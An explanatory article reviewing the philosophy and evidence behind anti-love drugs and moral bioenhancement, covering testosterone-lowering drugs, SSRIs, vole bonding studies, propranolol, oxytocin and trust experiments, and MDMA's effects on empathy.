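# Anti-love drugs and moral bioenhancement: what they suggest about minds that can edit their social drives

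## What are anti-love drugs and moral bioenhancement?

Anti-love drugs and moral bioenhancement are two proposals for changing, by biological means, how a person feels about other people. Someone might want an anti-love drug to stop loving a person who harmed them. *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues, 2013) quotes a woman who wrote to an internet support group ten months after leaving an abusive partner. She knew he was "a terrible person", but she kept breaking off with new men because she wished she were back with him, and she was afraid she would never be in love again. Someone might want moral bioenhancement to become better towards people in general, for example by being kinder or slower to hit out when provoked. Since 2008, philosophers and bioethicists have argued about whether drugs could bring about such changes and whether anyone should take them.

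Both wishes concern social drives, which are motives directed at other people, such as attachment, compassion, spite or the desire for approval. Hunger is not a social drive, because a person can satisfy it alone.

Earp and colleagues use the term "anti-love biotechnology" for drugs and other biological means of weakening lust, attraction or attachment. They do not expect there to be a single anti-love pill. A "vaccine" that kept someone from falling in love might work quite differently from an "antidote" to an existing love, and a drug that erased the memory of a past love would be different from both. The love need not be romantic, and their list of dangerous loves includes devotion to a cult leader as well as hopeless infatuation.

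Moral bioenhancement is the use of biomedical means to make a person's motives or conduct morally better. In *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas cite drugs that would reduce aggression, suppress racial bias or increase empathy as typical examples. "Morally better" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) notes that a follower of Kant might look for a stronger capacity to evaluate one's own motives, a follower of Aristotle for practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume for more sympathy.

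Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, gives a definition intended to be neutral between such views. People morally enhance themselves if they alter themselves in a way that makes it reasonable to expect that their future motives, taken in sum, will be morally better than they would otherwise have been. One motive can therefore get worse as long as the whole set improves. Because the test is what one could reasonably expect beforehand, an alteration that turns out badly may still count as an enhancement. The definition covers only motives, and Douglas does not claim that the enhanced person will necessarily act better.

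Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, also tie the idea to motivation. On their account, a person improves morally by becoming more disposed to try to do what they think is right, for its own sake. Someone who learns to swim can rescue drowning people, but this is not a moral improvement in any useful sense. Someone who behaves well from fear of punishment has not improved morally either.

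"Enhancement" normally means improving a person beyond what health requires, rather than treating an illness. Many of the cases in these debates have features of both. Earp and colleagues hold that the case for a treatment against love should depend on harm and well-being, and that it matters little whether the love counts as a disease.

### Wanting something, and wanting to be rid of the want

The woman in the support group wants her former partner back, but she also wants that longing to end. Philosophers call a desire for a thing or person a first-order desire, and a desire to have or be rid of another desire a second-order desire.

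A second-order desire can also be a desire to feel something more strongly. For example, a mother with postnatal depression may wish that she felt more for her baby. Savulescu and Sandberg (2008) mention this case in passing in *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage*, when they suggest that drugs might strengthen kinds of love other than romantic love.

Writers on the subject sometimes use the terms "first-order" and "second-order" loosely. Earp and colleagues describe Bonnie, whose husband beats her, as having a second-order desire to leave the relationship while her first-order bond to him holds her back. Strictly, a desire to leave is first-order, because it is about the relationship and not about another desire. Her desire would be second-order if she wished that she did not love him. The difference matters because some people would gladly leave but keep the love as a private sorrow,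 and an anti-love drug would offer them nothing they want. Second-order desires are also not necessarily wiser. For example, a man may be ashamed of his own tenderness and have a second-order desire to be rid of it.

### Lust, attraction and attachment

Most of the literature on love drugs uses a model from the biological anthropologist Helen Fisher, who divides love into three partly separate systems that evolved among mammals. The summary below follows Earp and colleagues.

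| System | Role in evolution | How it feels | Main chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lust | Promotes mating with a range of partners | Craving for sexual gratification | Testosterone, estrogen |
| Attraction | Narrows the choice to a particular partner | Exhilaration, focused attention, intrusive thoughts about the person | Adrenaline, dopamine, serotonin |
| Attachment | Keeps a couple together while they raise children | Calm and security | Oxytocin, vasopressin |

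Lust, attraction and attachment can operate separately, so a person can feel attached to a spouse, be infatuated with a colleague and lust after a stranger in the same week. Dividing love into these systems appeals to people who think about editing it, because it suggests that one system might be weakened without changing the others. But the systems overlap chemically. Testosterone can stimulate the production of vasopressin, for instance, and oxytocin can modify activity in the dopamine pathways, so a drug against lust might also affect attachment, in ways that vary from person to person.

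Fisher's model is one of several. Other psychologists also count three systems but name them attachment, caregiving and sex, and Earp and colleagues admit that their own choice of model is "fairly arbitrary". *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment* notes that Fisher not only links each part of love to a brain system but treats the two as the same thing, which is philosophically controversial. The debate about drugs needs only the weaker claim that changes in the brain affect feelings of love in roughly systematic ways.

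In *Love Drugs*, Earp and Savulescu add that love has a second side, made up of beliefs, norms and expectations, which can also affect the body. Their example is Oedipus, whose sex drive presumably fell without any drug when he learned that his lover was his mother.

### Where the two debates came from

Cures for love are ancient. Some healers let blood, and others prescribed exercise, plenty of water and a plain diet. The Roman poet Ovid wrote a poem of advice, the *Remedia amoris* ("The cure for love"), which recommends taking several lovers at once, keeping busy with friends or a war, avoiding sentimental verse, and dwelling on the beloved's faults. Ovid thought potions were useless and, as Earp and Savulescu report, warned readers against "harmful herbs" and the "magic arts". His own methods all work by changing what the lover does and thinks about.

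The modern debate began in February 2008, when the Oxford philosophers Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg proposed the opposite use of drugs, to keep marriages together. About two in five British marriages were heading for divorce, typically after about eleven years. Savulescu and Sandberg suggested an evolutionary reason. If people in the Stone Age married in their teens and lived to about thirty, death would have ended at least half of all marriages within fifteen years, and natural selection would have had little chance to favour bonds that last much longer. The arithmetic is rough, because an average lifespan of thirty includes children who died, and people who reached marrying age could expect to live longer. But their conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. They argued that evolution did not shape love to make lovers happy, so people have no duty to leave it unchanged. They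 listed ending relationships among the possible uses of such drugs, but wrote only about strengthening them.

A year later, in January 2009, Larry Young, a neurobiologist at Emory University who studies pair bonds, predicted in a *Nature* essay that drugs to "enhance or diminish our love for one another may not be far away". Earp and colleagues, including Savulescu and Sandberg, took up the idea of diminishing love and made it the subject of their 2013 article.

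The debate about moral bioenhancement also dates from 2008, when two papers argued for it on different grounds. Thomas Douglas, another Oxford philosopher, was answering critics who held that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. As a counter-example, he defended an individual's choice to improve their own motives. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu were concerned with the survival of the species. As Persson and Savulescu (2011) recall in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, their 2008 paper argued that human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools and is dangerously unfit for people who own weapons of mass destruction. They therefore called for a research programme on behalf of everyone.

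Savulescu helped to found both debates, and much of the early work in each comes from a small circle of colleagues at Oxford. Advocates typically defend anti-love drugs as good for the person who takes them, but moral bioenhancement as good for everyone else. Writers in both debates discuss the same hormone treatment for paedophilia, which the anti-love drug literature presents as a remedy for a harmful attraction and the bioenhancement literature as a moral improvement.

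### Four kinds of edit

People have always worked on their own feelings, as Ovid's readers did. In these two debates, though, the participants name the social motive they would change, give reasons for changing it, and have to answer critics who would leave it alone. This makes the debates the best-argued human cases of deliberately altering a social motive, and so the nearest precedent for a self-editing mind, meaning one that can add, remove, strengthen or weaken its own motives. But the proposals would change social drives in very different ways, and a precedent for one kind of change may not apply to another.

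The narrowest kind of edit weakens a feeling for one person. The woman in the support group needs this kind because she fears she will never feel love again, and a drug that dulled every attachment would make that fear come true. The edit she wants would end her attachment to one man and leave her capacity for attachment intact.

Weakening a whole drive is cruder than editing one bond. Persson and Savulescu give the example of hormonal castration, which reduces the sex drive of paedophiles and with it the risk that they will offend against children. Because it also removes sexual enjoyment altogether, they would prefer a future way of directing the desire towards adults. Such a treatment would change feelings towards a class of people, so it falls somewhere between editing one bond and editing a whole drive. The same is true of a drug against racial aversion, one of the two feelings that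 Douglas proposes to reduce; the other is impulsive violent aggression.

In other cases, a person wants to strengthen a social drive. Persson and Savulescu equate moral enhancement with strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. People readily feel for their families and for anyone they see suffering, but they feel little for strangers who are far away or not yet born. Persson and Savulescu hope that stronger altruism would extend to these strangers, but strengthening one social drive can weaken another. They accept that more altruism and a stronger sense of justice would somewhat loosen family ties, and they do not mind because they expect the loss to be nepotism.

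Improving control over a drive means leaving the drive as strong as before and changing how often the person acts on it. The nearest example in the literature is a Christian man who believed that an addiction to internet sex was ruining his marriage. A doctor prescribed naltrexone, a drug for alcohol dependence, to help him control his urges. He asked for control, but it is less clear that the drug was meant to provide it, since Earp and colleagues list naltrexone among the interventions against lust. The drug improved his control if his urges stayed as strong and he resisted them more often, but if the urges grew fainter, it weakened the drive instead.

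We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these has happened. Suppose a violent man stops hitting people. He may feel less anger, or more sympathy for the people who annoy him, which holds the anger back. Or he may be as angry as ever and have learned to wait. His neighbours are equally safe in each case, at least for now, but in the first case one of his motives has weakened, in the second another has grown stronger, and in the third his motives haven't changed.

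## Can any existing drug weaken love, lust or attachment?

Existing drugs can weaken lust, often severely. Researchers disagree about whether any drug weakens attraction, and most of the evidence on attachment comes from experiments on voles.

### Lust

Many common medicines lower sexual desire as a side effect. Earp and colleagues list almost all blood pressure pills, opiates such as morphine, statins, some heartburn drugs, the hair-loss drug finasteride and some epilepsy drugs, along with alcohol and tobacco. Doctors who want to lower desire on purpose usually target testosterone, the hormone that most affects desire in men.

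The brain releases gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH), which makes the pituitary gland release luteinising hormone, which makes the testes produce testosterone. Some drugs, such as flutamide, let the body produce testosterone but stop it from acting. Others, such as leuprolide and triptorelin, imitate GnRH continuously. Testosterone surges at first, then collapses when the pituitary stops responding. Degarelix, a newer drug for prostate cancer, blocks the GnRH signal, so testosterone falls to the level of a castrated man within three days, without the surge.

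Early studies of these drugs had no placebo group. Earp and colleagues describe one from 2001, in which Krueger and Kaplan gave flutamide and then leuprolide to 12 patients with problems such as paedophilia, voyeurism and compulsive use of prostitutes. Several patients improved, and Krueger and Kaplan thought leuprolide was promising, but all 12 had complications. Some could no longer have an erection or ejaculate. Others lost all sexual feeling and became severely depressed, and everyone on long-term treatment lost bone density. Some patients also had group therapy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the drugs.

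In *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020) supplied the missing placebo comparison. They recruited 52 help-seeking men with paedophilic disorder through a Swedish telephone helpline for unwanted sexuality. Half the men received degarelix and half a placebo, and neither they nor the psychiatrists who assessed them knew which. The main outcome was a risk score from 0 to 15 with five equally weighted parts: paedophilic attraction and the trouble it causes, sexual preoccupation, poor self-regulation, low empathy, and the man's own estimate of what he might do if he could not be caught.

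After two weeks, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 in the degarelix group and from 7.8 to 6.6 in the placebo group. The drug lowered the score by about 1.8 points more than placebo did (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.2), and by ten weeks the difference had grown to 2.2 points. Landgren and colleagues had decided in advance that a fall of five points would matter clinically. The drug produced a fall that large only in a subgroup of six high-scoring men, three of whom took it.

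Only the two sexual parts of the score clearly improved, while empathy and self-regulation hardly changed. So degarelix seems to have weakened the men's sexual drive without improving their control over it.

The score relies mainly on what the men said about themselves, and nobody has checked it against actual rates of abuse. The blinding was probably imperfect, because 22 of 25 men on degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with 1 of 26 on placebo. Many could have guessed what they had received. At ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men in the degarelix group denied any sexual attraction to minors, but so did 3 of the 26 on placebo.

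Most of the men who took degarelix also reported unwelcome effects on their bodies, and two went to hospital with increased suicidal thoughts. Even so, when asked whether they would like another injection, 15 said yes and 9 said no.

The scoring indicates that most of the men on degarelix lost much of their sex drive altogether, not only their desire for children. On the part for sexual preoccupation, a man scored one point if his general sex drive was ordinary, and zero only if it was unusually low. The degarelix group's average on this part fell from 1.6 to 0.4, which is possible only if most of the men scored zero.

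This is to be expected from how the drugs work. Testosterone travels in the blood to every part of the brain that responds to it. It affects how readily a man feels desire of any kind but does not specify whom he desires, so a drug that removes it cannot weaken desire for one target alone. The drugs also seem to weaken the feeling itself as well as the behaviour. *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders*, a systematic review, describes a brain-scan study of one man with paedophilia who took leuprolide. The review reports that his amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to erotic material, and that he found the material less erotic.

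Two of Krueger and Kaplan's patients may be exceptions. One said that ten months of drugs and group therapy had wiped out his sadistic obsession with young boys but not his interest in consensual sex with men. The other said that he exposed himself less but still had normal desires. If both were telling the truth, something in their treatment was selective, but it may have been the therapy rather than the drug. Or the drug may have weakened all their desires a little, which made it easier for them to give up the ones they disapproved of.

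The first patient said his obsession stayed away after the drugs stopped, but other patients have relapsed. In *Use of Testosterone‐Lowering Medication in Patients With Intellectual Disabilities*, Bentsen, Kjær and colleagues (2026) surveyed Danish clinics and found five men treated with these drugs. Problematic sexual behaviour decreased in four of them during treatment, and three relapsed when it ended. Five cases are too few to show how common relapse is, but they fit the idea that these drugs suppress desire only while a person takes them.

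A milder option is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), a common type of antidepressant that often lowers sexual desire. International psychiatric guidelines recommend adding an SSRI when talking therapy alone does not help enough with unwanted sexual interests, according to *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy*. SSRIs are also the main candidates for a drug to weaken attraction.

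### Attraction

The case for using SSRIs against attraction began with the observation that people newly in love think constantly about one person, much as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have thoughts they cannot put aside. In 1999 the Italian psychiatrist Donatella Marazziti and her colleagues looked for a shared chemical cause by measuring the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the signalling chemical serotonin back into cells. They measured it in blood platelets, which are easier to sample than brain cells. Earp and colleagues report that the new lovers and the patients with OCD had similarly low levels, below those of healthy volunteers. When Marazziti tested lovers again 12 to 18 months later, their levels were normal and their obsessive thoughts about the partner had gone.

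SSRIs act on this transporter and are a standard treatment for OCD. Earp and colleagues therefore suggested that the drugs might also dampen the obsessive side of new love.

The way Marazziti chose the lovers weakens this argument. They had all fallen in love within the past six months, spent at least four hours a day thinking about their partner, and had not yet had sex with them. The second condition selects people who are especially preoccupied, and the third may select people who are anxious or frustrated. The low transporter levels may therefore reflect preoccupation or anxiety more than love.

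The results of later blood tests are more confusing. *Refuting Six Misconceptions about Romantic Love* (Langeslag, 2024) cites a study in which women in love had more serotonin in their blood than other women, and those who thought most obsessively about their partner tended to have more of it. Bode and Kowal (2025), in *We know more and less about love*, also reject the idea that the serotonin mechanism behind OCD causes the obsessive thinking in love. They trace the claim to a 2005 review that drew on two brain-imaging studies and on Helen Fisher's model of lust, attraction and attachment, a model they consider outdated. If they are right, Fisher's three systems are still a convenient way to sort the drugs, but a drug that treats OCD might not affect attraction.

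SSRIs could also weaken attraction through emotional blunting, in which a person feels both good and bad emotions less strongly. Earp and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which 80% of patients on SSRIs said they were less able to cry, worry, become angry or care about other people's feelings. Larger surveys give somewhat lower figures. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) gives a typical range of about 40% to over 60% of people on antidepressants, although one survey of 953 people reached 71%. These figures may be too high, since people who feel numb have more reason to answer a survey about side effects. Depression itself can also cause numbness. But in experiments on healthy volunteers, a short course of SSRIs reduced the brain's response to both pleasant and unpleasant things, which suggests that the drugs are partly responsible.

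Does a person who feels less in general also love less? Three studies bear on this directly, and they disagree.

Marazziti, Akiskal and colleagues (2014), in *Dimorphic changes of some features of loving relationships during long-term use*, studied 192 outpatients with mild or moderate depression who were in a loving relationship. Each had taken a single antidepressant for at least six months, either an SSRI or a tricyclic, an older type that generally acts less on serotonin. In a questionnaire about how their feelings had changed since they started the drug, patients on SSRIs reported a greater effect on love and attachment than those on tricyclics, especially the men. According to Live Science's *Antidepressants Affect Feelings of Love for Partner*, the SSRI patients felt less at ease sharing their partner's thoughts and feelings, and wished less strongly that their love would last forever.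 These results depend on patients' memories of how they felt months or years earlier. The study also had no placebo group, and doctors may have prescribed SSRIs to different kinds of patient.

The second study, a dissertation by Dixie Meyer (2008), compared people who did and did not take SSRIs, in a sample of 165 who had been with their partner for at least two years. The quality of their relationships did not differ significantly after Meyer adjusted for factors that included interest in sex. Meyer had warned in 2007 that SSRIs might produce "a blandness that overwhelms the romantic relationship". SSRIs often reduce interest in sex, so the adjustment may have hidden part of the harm they do. Relationship quality is also a poor guide to the strength of love. Langeslag reports that among married people, satisfaction with the relationship had a correlation of 0.68 with attachment and only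 0.18 with infatuation, where 1 would be a perfect match.

*SSRI use is not associated with the intensity of romantic love* (Bode, Kowal and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest data, from a survey of 810 young adults in love. It found no link between SSRI use and the intensity of love, obsessive thinking about the partner, commitment or frequency of sex. The paper describes this as the first evidence on the question, overlooking Marazziti's 2014 study.

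The way participants were chosen limits what the result can show. *Popular antidepressants don't appear to dull romantic love, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that all 810 had been in love for less than two years and had scored high on a questionnaire about passionate love. Anyone who had fallen out of love because of an SSRI would not have been in the sample, as lead researcher Adam Bode acknowledges. Only 76 of the 810 were taking SSRIs, and the survey did not ask about dose or how long they had taken them. The study does show that plenty of people on SSRIs are passionately in love, so the drugs do not reliably suppress attraction, but it can't show how many people fall out of love because of them.

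None of the three studies randomly assigned people to a drug. To settle the question, researchers would have to give an SSRI or a placebo to people already in love and follow their feelings over several months.

If SSRIs do weaken attraction in some people, they probably do so by blunting emotion in general. A person who used one to get over a former partner might also feel less for their children and friends. De las Cuevas reports that people in acute distress may welcome this blunting as a relief, but find it alienating once they have recovered and want their feelings back. An SSRI may therefore be of some use in the worst weeks of a breakup, because it dulls pain along with other feelings.

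### Attachment

Most of what researchers know about blocking attachment comes from the prairie vole, a small rodent of the central United States. It belongs to the 3 to 5% of mammal species that live in monogamous pairs. A male and female share a nest, raise their pups together and drive off strangers. If one dies, the survivor will not accept a new mate.

To test whether a vole has bonded, researchers typically put its partner at one end of a cage and a stranger at the other, then measure how much time the vole spends with each. A female normally prefers a male she has mated with. Researchers can produce a bond without mating by infusing the hormone oxytocin into a female's brain or the related hormone vasopressin into a male's.

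In 2003, Liu and Wang tried to prevent the bond by giving some female voles a drug that blocks oxytocin and others a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. The females mated as usual but afterwards showed no preference for their partner. Either drug stopped the bond from forming, so both chemicals must be necessary. According to Earp and colleagues, oxytocin helps the vole to recognise an individual, and dopamine attaches pleasure to that individual. Larry Young, the neurobiologist who predicted drugs to diminish love, summed up the result: "They mate, it feels really good, and they move on". A female without oxytocin's signal still enjoys mating but does not connect the enjoyment with a particular male.

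Liu and Wang prevented a bond from forming, which would be little help to someone already in love. Aragona and colleagues came closer to an antidote in 2005. They injected already bonded male voles with a dopamine blocker in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Bonded males usually guard their mate and reject other females, but the treated males stopped guarding and became more receptive to new females.

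It isn't clear that these males had lost their attachment. *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment* argues that attachment is a settled disposition to think about, feel towards and treat someone in certain ways, which continues even when none of those thoughts or feelings is present. A drug may change what the article calls the "trappings" of attachment without changing the disposition. The article makes this point about drugs that are supposed to strengthen love, but it applies equally to drugs that are supposed to end it. A male who stops guarding his mate while a drug is in his brain may go back to her when it wears off, so researchers would have to test him again then to show that the bond had ended.

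In 2023, Berendzen and colleagues cast doubt on oxytocin's role in bonding. They bred prairie voles without the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which oxytocin normally acts and the most obvious target for an anti-attachment drug. These voles still formed pair bonds, whereas blocking oxytocin had prevented bonding in the earlier work. Voles that never had the receptor may develop another way of bonding as they grow up, while a normal adult whose oxytocin is suddenly blocked has no time to do so. Or the blocking drugs may have affected more than the oxytocin receptor.

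The evidence on humans is much more limited. In 2013, Earp and colleagues knew of no study that had given adults a drug to block oxytocin, vasopressin or dopamine and then measured their romantic attachment. They thought the animal findings were enough to clearly predict the result, but the human brain may be too different from the vole's for that prediction to hold. Langeslag knows of only one study that measured dopamine release while people looked at pictures of the person they loved. It found extra dopamine towards the front of the brain, but not in the regions where researchers most expected it.

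Another proposal is to treat love as an addiction. In 2012, Burkett and Young reviewed nearly 400 studies and concluded that social bonding and drug addiction involve overlapping brain regions and chemical signals. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest that addiction treatments might one day work against love. But the overlap also makes a selective drug harder to design. If love for a partner uses the same reward system as other pleasures and bonds, a drug that suppresses that system could weaken those too.

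### Aiming at one person

Langeslag describes a married person who wants to get over a crush without losing any love for their spouse. Drugs are poorly suited to this because the brain chemicals they act on are involved in both feelings and in many other functions.

The brain can switch off feelings for particular people. One example that Earp and colleagues discuss is the Westermarck effect, in which children who grow up together rarely find each other attractive as adults, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli communes where children were raised as a group. If this learning has a sensitive period, a future treatment might reopen it so that a person could stop desiring their present partner. Earp and colleagues say that nobody can do this now.

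The other example is Capgras delusion, a rare condition in which a person recognises the face of a spouse, sibling or friend but does not feel the usual emotion, and concludes that an impostor has replaced them. A drug that removed the emotion without causing the false belief would be close to what people want from an anti-love drug. But the delusion may be the person's attempt to explain the missing emotion, so a drug might not be able to remove the emotion without encouraging the delusion.

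One existing treatment aims at a specific memory. It uses propranolol, a blood pressure drug that some doctors also prescribe for post-traumatic stress, which seems to weaken the emotion attached to a memory while leaving the memory itself in place. In theory, recalling a memory makes it briefly changeable, so a drug taken around that time can alter how the brain stores it again. Propranolol itself is no more selective than the other drugs, and the treatment is specific only because the patient chooses which memory to recall.

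In 2022, Lonergan and colleagues gave propranolol to people whose romantic partners had betrayed them, then had them deliberately recall the betrayal. The trial was open-label, so everyone knew they were getting the drug. Any improvement could have come from the drug, from the expectation of getting better, or from going over the painful event with a professional.

A placebo group would solve that problem, but it would not show that propranolol weakens love. The treatment is for distress about a betrayal, and a person may feel less distressed about an affair while loving their partner as much as before. Someone who wants to stay away from an unfaithful partner might even find it harder once the memory no longer hurts.

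Experiments without drugs confirm that distress and love can change separately. Langeslag describes studies of people who had recently been through a breakup. Distracting themselves made them feel better without reducing their love, while dwelling on their former partner's bad qualities weakened their love but made them feel worse. Ovid recommended both methods two thousand years ago. The second has a precision that the drugs lack, because a person can think about a former partner's faults without thinking less of anyone else.

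No drug has yet matched this. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (Long, 2025) discusses a hypothetical pill that ends love for one former partner. A doctor could prescribe the woman who still longed for her abusive boyfriend something that might lower her sex drive or dull her distress, but researchers have not shown that any drug would end her love for him and leave her able to love someone else.

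## Can any existing drug raise empathy or lower aggression?

MDMA (ecstasy) makes people feel more of what others feel for a few hours, at least in laboratory tests. It has the most consistent evidence of any drug in this debate. Oxytocin, once a leading candidate for moral bioenhancement, does not make people in general more trusting. Sertraline, a common antidepressant, did no better than a placebo at keeping violent men from reoffending.

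### Oxytocin and trust

According to *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), Savulescu and Persson suggested in 2012 that oxytocin, the hormone involved in pair bonding in voles, might increase "pro-social attitudes, like trust, sympathy and generosity". Much of the enthusiasm for the hormone goes back to a single 2005 paper, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or placebo and had them play an economic game with strangers for real money.

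In this "trust game", an investor and a trustee each start with 12 units of money. The investor can send any amount to the trustee, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee then decides how much to give back. If the investor sends 8 units, the trustee has 36 to keep or share. A purely selfish trustee would keep everything, so an investor who expects selfishness should send nothing. Researchers therefore use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

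Investors who took oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 units, compared with 8.1 on placebo, and 13 of the 29 men on oxytocin sent everything they had. In a second experiment, chance rather than a trustee decided the outcome, and oxytocin made no difference. Kosfeld and colleagues took this to mean that the hormone affects trust in people, not willingness to take risks.

However, oxytocin did not make trustees return more money. Returning money is the generous act in this game, while sending it is partly a bet on someone else's generosity. So even at face value, the experiment did not suggest that oxytocin makes people treat others better. The statistical evidence was also thin. Kosfeld and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and their result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance on the more usual two-sided test.

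Six later experiments tried to replicate the finding, at least roughly. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) pooled their data with the original study's, for a total of 481 people. Oxytocin raised investment by 0.077 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.124 to 0.278), a tiny effect that could easily be chance. The effect was this small although Nave and colleagues had made choices that favoured oxytocin, such as leaving out games against partners whom the experimenters had described as unreliable.

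Some of the six experiments had seemed to support a narrower claim. In one, Baumgartner and colleagues told players that half of their partners had betrayed them. Players on placebo then invested less, while those on oxytocin invested as much as before. But when Klackl and colleagues repeated the procedure without the brain scanner used in the original, oxytocin made no such difference. In another experiment, oxytocin had its largest effect when the "partner" was a computer that returned money at random, which suggests that the drug made people more willing to take risks rather than more trusting.

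An experiment that did not use the trust game produced an even more dramatic result. Sixty people answered questions about their sexual habits and fantasies, then put their answers in an envelope that they could seal and tape shut. On placebo, 80% sealed and taped it, but only 7% did so on oxytocin. However, the experimenter knew who had received which spray and may have influenced them unintentionally. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports that the same research group repeated the experiment twice with an experimenter who did not know, and neither attempt reproduced the effect. These results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

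It isn't even certain that the oxytocin spray reaches the brain. Nave and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had checked whether it raised oxytocin levels in the fluid around the human brain and spinal cord, and only three participants received the hormone. Their levels rose after 75 minutes, but researchers typically test behaviour after about 45.

Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 paper, joined a much larger study of whether oxytocin raises trust, reported in *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020). The researchers registered their hypothesis with a journal before collecting data, then tested 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some of the men sat around a table in groups of eight before playing, and others never met. The researchers expected oxytocin to raise trust among those who had met, but it did not. They concluded that oxytocin does not raise trust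 in every person and situation.

They found one exception. Among men who had never met, those who had scored low on a trust questionnaire invested more if they had taken oxytocin. The researchers had not predicted this, so they advised caution. Anyone who looks at enough subgroups will usually find one in which a drug seems to work.

Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026) tested this exception in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They recruited 359 men with low trust scores, stated their hypothesis in advance, and kept the players anonymous. Men on oxytocin sent about 15% more money. When they added 219 similar men from an earlier sample, the figure rose to 16.9%. The 15% figure is better evidence, because the hypothesis seems to have come from the earlier results.

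Fehr's university, the University of Zurich, presents this result as robust evidence of a selective effect in its press release, *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. But the experiment included no trusting men, so it can't show by itself that they respond differently. Kroll and colleagues tested 211 people and combined their data with data from 321 people in Declerck's study. In the combined group, oxytocin had no meaningful effect on trust, regardless of how trusting people usually were.

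These results may be compatible, because showing that a drug affects two groups differently takes far more people than showing that it affects one, and a study of men in general includes fewer distrustful men than a study that recruits only them. Vogt's experiment is the more direct test, so a modest effect in distrustful men is now the best-supported claim about oxytocin and trust. The claim would be more secure if a team without Fehr or Declerck, who both worked on the 2020 study, repeated the experiment.

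If the effect is real, nobody yet knows which motive or belief oxytocin changes. Fehr suggests that it may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or weaken the fear of being cheated. If it weakens the fear, a person might take a chance on a stranger they still expect to be dishonest.

### Oxytocin and group loyalty

Critics of moral bioenhancement often say that oxytocin makes people kinder only to their own side. They rely mainly on experiments that the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his team published in 2010 and 2011. In the first set, men on oxytocin cooperated more with their own small group and were more willing to act against a rival group that threatened it. In the second, Dutch men decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Those on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with a foreign name, while those on placebo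 treated the two alike.

Oxytocin may also affect honesty. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* describes an experiment by Shalvi and colleagues in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own success, so they could lie to earn money for their group. The men given oxytocin lied more and did so faster.

The philosopher Veljko Dubljević and the ethicist Eric Racine featured such findings prominently in their review of moral enhancement technologies. The evidence does not support a claim as firm as Dubljević's summary in Lab Manager's *Study: 'Moral Enhancement' Technologies Are Neither Feasible Nor Wise*, that oxytocin promotes trust "but only in the in-group". The men in Vogt's experiment sent more money to anonymous strangers, whom they had no reason to see as part of their group. In 2012, Salomon Israel and colleagues found that oxytocin increased giving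 both to a person's own group and to a wider pool that included outsiders. A year later, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported that it increased Jewish Israelis' empathy for Palestinians in pain.

Nave and colleagues include ethnocentrism among the topics on which oxytocin research has produced contradictory results and very few direct replications. If the small size of the 2005 trust experiment is a reason to distrust it, De Dreu's work therefore deserves equal caution. Both research programmes also used the same kind of nasal spray, which may not reach the brain.

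Many researchers now think oxytocin has no fixed social effect. According to the review *Context-dependent oxytocin receptor signaling*, recent theories hold that it changes how much attention people pay to social cues and how much they rely on past experience, so its effect depends on the person and the situation. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports a possible example, in which the hormone increased donations from men who had suffered more adversity as children.

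This may be true, but a theory that allows oxytocin to make people either kinder or less kind can explain almost any result after the fact. In an earlier experiment by Declerck and colleagues, oxytocin made people inclined to look after themselves more cooperative with someone they had already met and more self-interested when everyone was anonymous, whereas in the 2020 study the only hint of a benefit came from men who had not met. To choose between such explanations, researchers have to say beforehand who will respond and when, as Vogt and colleagues did. In *The active monitoring of oxytocin research evidence (AMORE) platform*, Iversen, Alaerts and colleagues, a group of 24 specialists setting up continuously updated reviews of the field, rate the certainty of the existing evidence as generally low.

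### Feeling with other people

Empathising with a person is different from trusting them or wishing them well. Empathy has at least two parts. Emotional empathy means feeling what another person appears to feel, while cognitive empathy means recognising or understanding it.

Oxytocin's reputation for increasing empathy comes partly from a test of emotion recognition. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes how Domes and colleagues showed 30 people 36 photographs and asked them to choose which of four words described each person's emotional state. They got about 27 right after oxytocin and about 26 after placebo. This is a small gain, and recognising emotions can help someone deceive people as well as care for them.

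The results for MDMA are more impressive. In one test of empathy, researchers show volunteers photographs of people in emotional situations. To measure cognitive empathy, they ask what each person is feeling, and to measure emotional empathy, they ask how strongly the volunteer feels for or with that person. In 2017, Kim Kuypers and colleagues combined six studies in which 118 people took the test both on MDMA and on placebo. MDMA raised emotional empathy and left cognitive empathy unchanged.

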